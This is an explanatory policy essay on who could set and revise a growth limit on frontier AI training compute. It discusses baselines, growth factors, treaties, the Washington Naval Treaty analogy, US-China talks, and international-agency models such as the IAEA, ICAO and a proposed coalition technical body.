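# Who could set and revise a limit on the growth of frontier AI training compute

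## What is a compute growth allowance, and what has to be decided about it?

A compute growth allowance is a rule that limits how fast the largest AI training runs may grow. It caps the computation a developer may use to train a model and multiplies that cap each year by a stated growth factor, so a factor of 2 doubles the cap every year. The rule is milder than a pause, because developers can still train larger models, but stricter than the compute thresholds in some existing laws, which require developers to report or test large models without limiting training compute.

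The idea is part of a wider debate about "pacing", which Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes as choosing how fast AI development proceeds. Leicht complains that no one knows how to implement it. A growth allowance is one fairly concrete way to do so, but some body, the rate-setter, must have the authority to set and change the permitted growth rate.

### Training compute and why it is a candidate for limits

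Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a month or fewer chips in a year, so a ceiling in FLOP limits the size of the run without restricting the choice of hardware.

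Compute matters because models trained with more of it make fewer errors, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions could barely do arithmetic, then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Abilities may therefore still improve suddenly under a limit that rises steadily.

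In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give four reasons to limit compute rather than data or algorithms. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. Governments can withhold chips because they are physical goods, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can measure how many chips there are and what they do. Very few companies can design the chips, make the machines that produce them or build the data centres that house them. Heim and colleagues add that several of the underlying report's nineteen co-authors work at OpenAI, and call suspicion of bias towards developers "healthy".

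Compute is still an imperfect proxy for ability, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed to reach a given level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that equates this gain to a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held, the effective scale of training could grow about 2.5-fold a year under a fixed ceiling, and about fourfold a year under a ceiling that rose 1.58-fold annually. A limit on compute might also slow algorithmic work, but according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), only very tight caps would slow it dramatically.

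*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if returns to scale diminish, developers with modest budgets will eventually come close to the frontier, and restricting total compute may not stop powerful AI from becoming available everywhere. Heim and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that as long as more compute keeps improving models, a small number of actors will build the most capable ones, and governments can reach those actors. On that view, a growth allowance can control how fast the frontier advances, but it does much less about the spread of capabilities behind the frontier or about small specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train.

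### The arithmetic of the ceiling

The rule fits in one line:

C(t) = C0 × g^t

C0 is the baseline, the amount of compute from which permitted growth starts. The growth factor is g, and t is the number of years since the baseline date. Proposals often state growth in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. Raising 10 to the number of orders of magnitude per year gives g, so 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is a growth factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, which is growth of about 58% a year.

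Take an illustrative baseline of 10^27 FLOP.

| Growth factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | Ceiling after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.2 | 18 months | 10^28 FLOP |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12 months | 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 4.5 | 0.65 | 5.5 months | 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5.2 months | 3.1 × 10^30 FLOP |

Between the first row and the third the factor not quite triples, yet after five years the ceilings are more than 180-fold apart.

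The last row is roughly what developers do now without any limit. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 (updated November 5, 2026). Older sources usually give a factor of 4 to 5, the range Epoch AI used to recommend.

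An annual growth factor of 4.5 would barely limit growth, since after five years the largest run would be only about four months behind the present trend. With a factor of 1.58, a tenfold increase would take five years, compared with about 17 months on the present trend.

Growth in training compute may also slow without any rule. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips. If they did not, a permitted growth factor that restrained them in 2026 might no longer have any effect in 2029.

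### Nardo's target

The best-known version of the idea is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), a short post from March 2023 proposing that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. Nardo credited the figure to the researcher Jaime Sevilla and modelled the target on the 2°C goal in the Paris climate agreement, a clear number around which people with different reasons and different policies could organise.

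Nardo fixed the baseline at 10^24 FLOP on January 1, 2022, which produces a ceiling for every year. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month as the post. Training it took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the ceiling would not have allowed until March 2029. The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 80 times the 2026 ceiling of 6.3 × 10^24.

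Nardo argued that going faster would bring little social or economic benefit because an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. The post proposed no law, treaty or institution because the target was meant to unite people who disagreed about those. It therefore sets a number and a start date but gives nobody the authority to apply them, or to change the number if it turns out to be wrong.

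### What a rate-setter has to decide

A rule based on a target like this has to specify at least six things: the baseline, the growth factor, what counts toward the limit, who is exempt, how the rule can change, and what happens to violators.

Public records are a poor basis for setting the baseline. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that developers do not publish the training compute of their leading models. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of the models have no estimate. At a growth factor of 1.58, an error of that size equals more than seven years of permitted growth, so a careless baseline could matter more than the choice of growth factor. A regulator with the power to demand the figures could fix most of this.

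The start date is harder to decide, because it favors some parties over others. Nardo deliberately chose a date in the past, because if the count starts on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wants a looser limit gains by delaying. But with a past date, companies that have already trained models above the ceiling keep them, while everyone else has to wait years to catch up and so has little reason to sign.

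Hardware growth is a useful comparison when choosing the annual growth factor. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter multiplies by about 2.5 every year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Sustained for five years, that would multiply quarterly sales by nearly 100, while a factor of 1.58 would multiply the largest permitted run by 10. The supply of chips that could carry out a forbidden run would grow, increasing both the temptation to cheat and the size of the jump if the rule ever lapsed. A factor near 2.5 would avoid most of that build-up but would restrain training compute much less. Because the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys rises 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, a factor of 1.58 would let a developer raise its hardware budget for the largest run by only about 6% annually.

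A growth allowance needs a definition of which compute counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. A rule that counted only that run would give developers a reason to shift work into later phases. Nardo's measure closes some of these gaps. It includes the compute of any earlier model that a developer builds on, adds up the compute of the parts of a combined system, and scales the count upwards when a major new algorithm makes training more efficient. If that last correction covered all algorithmic progress, and efficiency doubled every nine months, a 1.58 allowance would require the actual compute in the largest run to shrink by more than a third every year.

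The allowance must also specify whether compute is counted per training run, per developer or per country. A ceiling per run is the simplest, but it permits any number of runs just below it. A ceiling per developer would bind unevenly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3 times a year, so limiting each developer's spending growth to 3 times a year would slow Anthropic but not OpenAI. A ceiling per developer would also miss a good deal of hardware, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

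The choice of formula matters even more if the allowance is counted per country. About 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Applying the same growth factor to both countries would preserve this ratio of roughly seven to one and widen the absolute gap every year. China would have reason to object to that, and the United States would have reason to object to any formula that let China catch up.

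Some proposals limit how companies divide up their compute, without setting a ceiling on any one training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable, for instance at 15%, and having independent auditors check the company's disclosures.

The first question about exemptions is how large a training run must be for the limit to apply. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but that the median number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay at 14 to 16. Monitoring only the runs near the ceiling would be manageable for a rate-setter, though there would probably be more of them than this forecast implies, because a binding ceiling would leave the leading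 developers clustered just below it. Whether to exempt safety research, medical models or military projects is a separate question, and every exemption would give developers an incentive to describe their runs as qualifying.

The rule also needs a revision process. Heim and colleagues warn that compute thresholds go out of date quickly and recommend built-in reviews. Somebody has to decide how often the reviews happen, what evidence counts, and which growth factor applies if the rate-setter fails to agree on a new one.

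A fine does little good after the event if the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. Heim and colleagues think such cases may justify control in advance. Chips are the natural means of control, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest ones conditional on joining a regulatory scheme.

### Technical questions and choices about risk

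Some of these are questions of fact that measurement can help answer: how much compute the largest run used, whether inspectors can detect a hidden one, how quickly algorithms improve, and how a factor of 2 would change the date at which some dangerous ability appears. The last is very uncertain, but engineers and forecasters are still the right people to ask.

Forecasts alone cannot settle the growth factor. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that restrictions delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Two experts could agree on every forecast and still choose different factors, because one gives more weight to delayed medicines and the other to a possible catastrophe. Better data will also not settle the baseline date, the exemptions, the severity of penalties or the division between countries, because these choices involve judgements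 about who should bear the burden.

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how much a limit can depend on a value judgement. It considers letting regulators limit risk directly, and gives the example of a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month. The group calls that "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It reached 1% by asking how low the United States could push the risk on its own while staying ahead of China. Someone who started from the risk that the public accepts in other technologies would get a far smaller number. A compute growth factor such as 1.58 also involves a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, but the judgement is harder to see in the number.

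### Who might choose the number

There are five main candidates for setting and revising the rate. Governments could negotiate it in a treaty and renegotiate it when it needs to change. An international technical agency could set it under powers granted by its member states. National regulators could coordinate on matching rates without a treaty. A single national regulator could impose a rate on the developers within its reach. Finally, the frontier developers, meaning the companies and state projects that train at or near the largest scale, could agree on a rate among themselves.

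None of them held this power in early December 2026. Current and forthcoming state laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in the US Congress, including the SAFE AI Act, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation to govern the pace of development. His company, Anthropic, has taken voluntary steps in that direction, but they don't bind its competitors.

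## Could governments negotiate the rate in a treaty?

The states bound by a treaty would negotiate its baseline and growth factor themselves. Each government would then impose the resulting ceiling on the developers in its territory.

The best argument for a treaty is that rivals would slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American AI companies whose leaders increasingly think that progress may have to slow, but none of whom can slow down alone without losing ground to the others. Governments have the same problem. The standard objection to limiting American developers is that China would overtake them. A treaty that binds both countries largely answers that objection, provided each can check what the other is doing. A government that has agreed to limit growth to a factor of 2 will also find it hard to complain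 later that foreigners imposed the limit.

A treaty would also make it harder for developers to avoid the limit by moving abroad, and few countries would have to sign it. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and the companies that design and make AI chips are all in those two countries or in places under their strong influence. Members could therefore refuse to sell chips to any country that offered to host developers avoiding the limit.

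### Who decides in the existing proposals

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted a treaty for a global compute cap, which is much stricter than a growth allowance. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP (the "Moratorium Threshold") and regulate those above 10^21 (the "Danger Threshold"). The ban covers developing, possessing and using these systems, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which took more than 20 times the permitted compute. The draft has no schedule for raising the ceiling. The drafters recognise that better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute over time, which is an argument for lowering the threshold.

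The draft is unclear about who would change the thresholds. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which "would be responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The draft has no voting rule for the yearly conference and no procedure for resolving a dispute between the conference and the agency, so a government deciding whether to sign could not tell if it would keep a veto over the limit.

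The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario, not a legal text. It describes what the group thinks the United States and China should do. In the scenario, the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, then set a ceiling on AI capabilities. In Alexander's summary, they raise the ceiling at the same rate and time until they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. Other countries follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits, but have little or no vote. The plan also limits compute. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, covers a cap of one doubling a year, run as a cap-and-trade scheme.

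The plan also warns about going too slowly, mainly because agreements fall apart. Alexander points to the START and New START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which barely survived two years. If a compute treaty is likely to last ten or twenty years, its members need a growth factor high enough to get what they want from AI within that time. A very low factor makes sense only if the treaty can last much longer.

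*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. It quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the dispute goes up to the two presidents. They bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that applies to both countries. The scenario's general rule is that a practice ends up banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic replies that states sign agreements to limit such contests, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as an example. Such a procedure may also be hard to create, because two members cannot form a majority against each other and neither would happily give third countries the deciding vote.

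One of the scenario's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better mechanism. The author thought full transparency combined with case-by-case bargaining would still be a big improvement on the present. That is a fair answer for an occasional dispute over a new technique, but it is less convincing for a growth factor, which governments would have to reconsider regularly. If every change needs both governments' agreement, the existing factor stays in force whenever they disagree, so the country that prefers it can keep it by refusing to agree.

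### From bargaining to withdrawal

Bargaining can stall before anyone discusses a rate. Negotiators need to know how much compute the other side's largest runs have used, and neither governments nor companies like to reveal that. They also have to agree on what to count.

The next obstacle is ratification. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or a political commitment. That is quicker, but a later president can also drop it quickly, as Donald Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it is unlikely to reject one that the party leadership has signed.

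Miotti's draft treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither trained frontier models. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite problem because 44 named states must ratify it. Several have not, so it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. A compute treaty could avoid both problems by requiring only the United States and China to ratify it. Each government would still need domestic law to bind its developers.

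Miotti's draft would also let a state withdraw on six months' notice if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal from a compute treaty is especially dangerous because the chips accumulated under the limit would allow a sudden jump in training compute. To deter this, the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own as a result. The critical essay argues that governments would be unlikely to accept this. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI advance might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

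Unless the treaty contained a faster adjustment procedure, governments would have to repeat most of these steps whenever they wanted to change the rate.

### The dispute over baselines

Suppose the leading country's largest training run used 10^27 FLOP and the follower's used 10^26. If the treaty lets each country double every year from its own baseline, the follower stays ten times behind for as long as the treaty lasts.

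The follower's lag in time also gets longer. It would need 40 months to reach 10^27 FLOP with an annual growth factor of 2, and five years with 1.58, instead of about 17 months on the present trend. The follower could reasonably see the treaty as making it wait for a level of compute it would otherwise have reached soon.

A common ceiling has the opposite effect. Suppose everyone may train up to 10^27 FLOP at first and the ceiling doubles each year. A follower that starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year catches up with the leader in two and a half years. If the ceiling rises by a factor of only 1.58 a year, the follower catches up in two years. A stricter rate therefore ends the leader's advantage sooner, so a leading government that wants to go slowly for safety reasons may still ask for a higher factor.

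This assumes that the follower can get the chips it needs. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power, it would need ten years to reach a ceiling that doubled every year. Export controls could therefore preserve a lead even under a common ceiling, so the follower would probably insist on negotiating about them too.

A third possibility is to give the two countries different factors until they meet.

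| Rule | Leader's limit after five years | Follower's limit after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate baselines, both double each year | 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Common ceiling from 10^27, doubling each year | 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Separate baselines, 1.58 for the leader and 2.5 for the follower | 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP | 9.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

Plan A is closest to the common ceiling. Alexander expects China to accept it partly because China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing, time to catch up and access to algorithms, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Some American developers would also object to a tie.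 Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead, and treats access to chips as the most important ingredient.

Different factors for the two countries might be an easier compromise, since the leader would keep a shrinking advantage for several years. But each side would still have to believe that the other had reported its starting figure honestly.

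### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments faced a similar problem when they negotiated limits on battleships. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the great powers stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had. He used existing strength as the baseline. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60%. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for the lower figure. Japan accepted 60% in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

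Even one ship could change the baseline. Hughes listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and therefore due for scrapping, but Japan insisted on keeping it. To restore the balance, the conference let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. The limits rose from 500,000 to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy received 175,000 each. The ratio is usually given as 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

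The five powers signed in February 1922, less than three months after the conference opened. The treaty largely ended the race in battleships for more than a decade, even though the countries distrusted one another. However, the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on their number, so navies built many ships of just that size. Italy's *Zara* class and several Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the limit, and the United States relied on a generous reading of one clause to build two aircraft carriers heavier than the general rule allowed. A compute treaty that counted only pre-training, or only runs above a certain size, would invite the same behaviour.

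The dispute over the ratio finally broke the treaty. By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit" for all the main naval powers, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice that December, which under the treaty's terms ended it for every country at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit for a single ship. The ratio was not Japan's only reason to leave; its expansion in China mattered above all the others. Still, Japan had accepted a permanently lower limit when it was weak and rejected it when it felt stronger. A compute treaty that applied equal growth factors to unequal baselines would carry the same risk.

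Compute is also harder to limit than battleships were. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, while a training run takes months inside a building. Governments negotiated the naval treaty quickly, but it took another 18 months to enter into force. At the present growth rate, the largest training run would become about eleven times larger in that time.

### Would the United States and China agree in time?

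Some people in the industry want an agreement. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask for a particular limit. In its response, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI and offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

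That government has been talking to China, but about other things. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed in May that the two countries would hold talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had held the first round by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

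On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would use their planned dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

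Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific result afterwards, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States had also tightened its controls on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the threats to the détente.

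So the objection that the two countries will not agree is well supported for now. Their governments can discuss AI and even accept a shared principle, but there is no public sign that they have started negotiating over training compute. The American president also opposes the kind of agreement that would contain a limit. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A gives its own proposal only a 5 to 20% chance.

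China's position could also change. The critical essay on Plan A estimates that the United States leads by perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A country that expects to win has little reason to accept intrusive inspections. The author who replied conceded this but added that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up. Agreement may be most likely when both sides are unsure who will win, a condition negotiators cannot create.

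A treaty could also take effect too late. The AI Futures Project wants strict pacing to begin at about the point where AI can fully automate coding, and its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. If the two countries signed a treaty at the end of 2027 and it took as long to enter into force as the naval treaty did, it would take effect in the middle of 2029, later than several of those forecast dates.

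### Starting with domestic limits

Governments could act before they have a treaty. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States limit its own developers first and then try to extend the limit to China. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. If China does not follow, the United States would at least have learned how to run such a limit. Domestic limits would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less advanced ones to copy or steal.

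The main weakness of domestic limits is that the American lead over China is short. The group estimates that the lead is four to eight months in raw capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Domestic limits could therefore provide about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. The United States might also lose some bargaining power by restraining itself before China has offered anything, although it could reduce that loss by announcing that it would relax the limit if China sped up.

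People who favor slowing down disagree about how much a year of delay would help. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and so will probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and Lifland thinks Amodei believes a domestic slowdown may be enough.

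## Should an international agency set the rate or only inspect compliance?

Governments that find it too slow to renegotiate a growth factor could hand part of the job to an international agency. Its mandate could be to inspect whether countries stay within a limit set by others, or to write or change the limit itself.

Calls for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, often don't specify whether the agency would set the rate or only inspect compliance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both proposed such an agency by mid-2023, as Afina and Lewis (2023) noted in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Altman repeated the call at a summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to Kalak (2026) in *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a US-led body with China as a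 member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the body's purpose as coordination on "AI safety, standards and oversight", which could include setting the rate, inspecting compliance, or both.

Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, treats access as a key part of such an agency, which would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* calls for an agency that supports common standards and monitoring but does not license every model. Neither description settles who would choose a growth factor.

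### What the nuclear agency does

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is mainly an inspector. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. Each government declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration by weighing material, taking samples, and checking seals and cameras. If inspectors find a problem, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether the country has broken its agreement. The board can report the country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the council can impose sanctions.

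The Non-Proliferation Treaty, not the IAEA, determined which countries may have nuclear weapons, by recognising the five that had exploded one before 1967. Governments also negotiated the limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which capped Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and its enrichment level at 3.67%, both for 15 years. The IAEA had no say in those limits but measured whether Iran kept to them. That is probably the closest nuclear parallel to inspecting a compute ceiling.

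Afina and Lewis object that nuclear technology and AI are very different. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield answers that a trained model may be intangible software, but inspectors can see the equipment that trains it. This is a good answer when the limit applies to training, as a growth allowance does.

A more serious difficulty is that the IAEA has little experience policing great powers. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. A compute agency would have to do its most intrusive work in those two countries. Reporting either of them to the Security Council would achieve little, because both have a veto.

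A finding by inspectors also does not determine what happens next. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Brundage concludes from this case that an IAEA for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

### Aviation standards and the right to opt out

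The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can write rules. Its Council, which the member states elect, adopts standards on matters such as pilot licensing and aircraft safety by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval within a set period. Even then, a country that finds it impracticable to comply can file a "difference", a notice of how its own rules differ from the standard.

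ICAO also audits how well countries oversee aviation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes ICAO and its counterpart for shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), as combining standards, oversight, accident investigation and audits. But the paper warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

A copy of the aviation system would fail partly because countries could file differences. In aviation, a country that falls below the minimum standard mostly hurts itself, since other countries may refuse to recognise its pilots' licences and its aircraft's certificates. But a country that opted out of a growth limit would gain an advantage over the others. Suppose the agency sets a growth factor of 1.58 a year and one country files a difference and uses 3. After five years, that country's ceiling would be 243 times its starting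 level, while everyone else's would be about ten times. The others would probably file differences too, and the actual growth factor would drift towards the highest that any major AI power insisted on.

Members of the International Whaling Commission can opt out of a catch limit by objecting before a deadline, and when one objects, the others get extra time to do the same. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. The suspension survived largely because few other countries wanted to keep whaling, whereas many would want more compute.

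An opt-out would do less harm if it only allowed a country to increase its training compute more slowly than the agreed rate. Opting out could also bring a penalty, such as losing access to AI chips.

### What the AI proposals would let an agency do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes between tasks that the phrase "IAEA for AI" combines. An organisation could set standards, monitor whether governments adopt and enforce them, or inspect large data centres directly.

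In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues concentrate on monitoring governments. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or AI projects, for compliance with international standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names ICAO and the IMO as models.

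If this design were applied to a growth allowance, each country would write the ceiling into its own law. The organisation would check that the law matched the agreed factor and that the national regulator enforced it. This requires less access than sending foreign inspectors into every data centre, but it depends on national regulators being honest. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exceed the ceiling in a military project without losing its certificate.

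Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of the largest training runs, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement and a joint AI project between the United States and its allies. The agency would write safeguard standards and monitor compliance, with data centre inspections as a long-term goal. The chips agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. This would be a strong sanction because few companies can make the chips.

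Belfield's agency would therefore set standards for matters such as risk assessments, model testing and information security, based on practices that national testing bodies already shared. National regulators might have to approve large training runs in advance, but the proposal does not give the agency a compute ceiling to raise or lower. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, in which case it could not set a rate for both leading countries anyway.

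Four researchers at a European think tank have proposed giving an international body more direct power over compute thresholds. In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024) call for the G7 countries to back a consortium that would keep a register of large computing clusters, define the amount of compute above which training counts as high-risk, and regularly adjust that threshold. This is close to setting a rate, but crossing the threshold would mark a training run as high-risk without prohibiting it. The consortium's member states would govern it together, but the proposal has no voting rule.

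### The 30-day power in the November 2025 agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out these powers in much more detail. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, wrote the draft agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The upper limit is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The agreement would come close to banning frontier training, but a growth allowance could use the same division of powers.

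The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, oversees the body. The council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. It acts by consensus, and each of its members can veto any decision of the technical body.

The technical body proposes changes to the compute thresholds, and either government can block them. If inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general can change a threshold immediately. That change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so the technical body can set the limit alone only temporarily. The other member states can recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them.

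The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. The technical body "may modify" the thresholds under one article but "proposes" changes under another. An ordinary change might therefore take effect unless someone vetoes it, or only after both governments approve it. Negotiators would have to settle which, because the answer determines what happens when a government does nothing.

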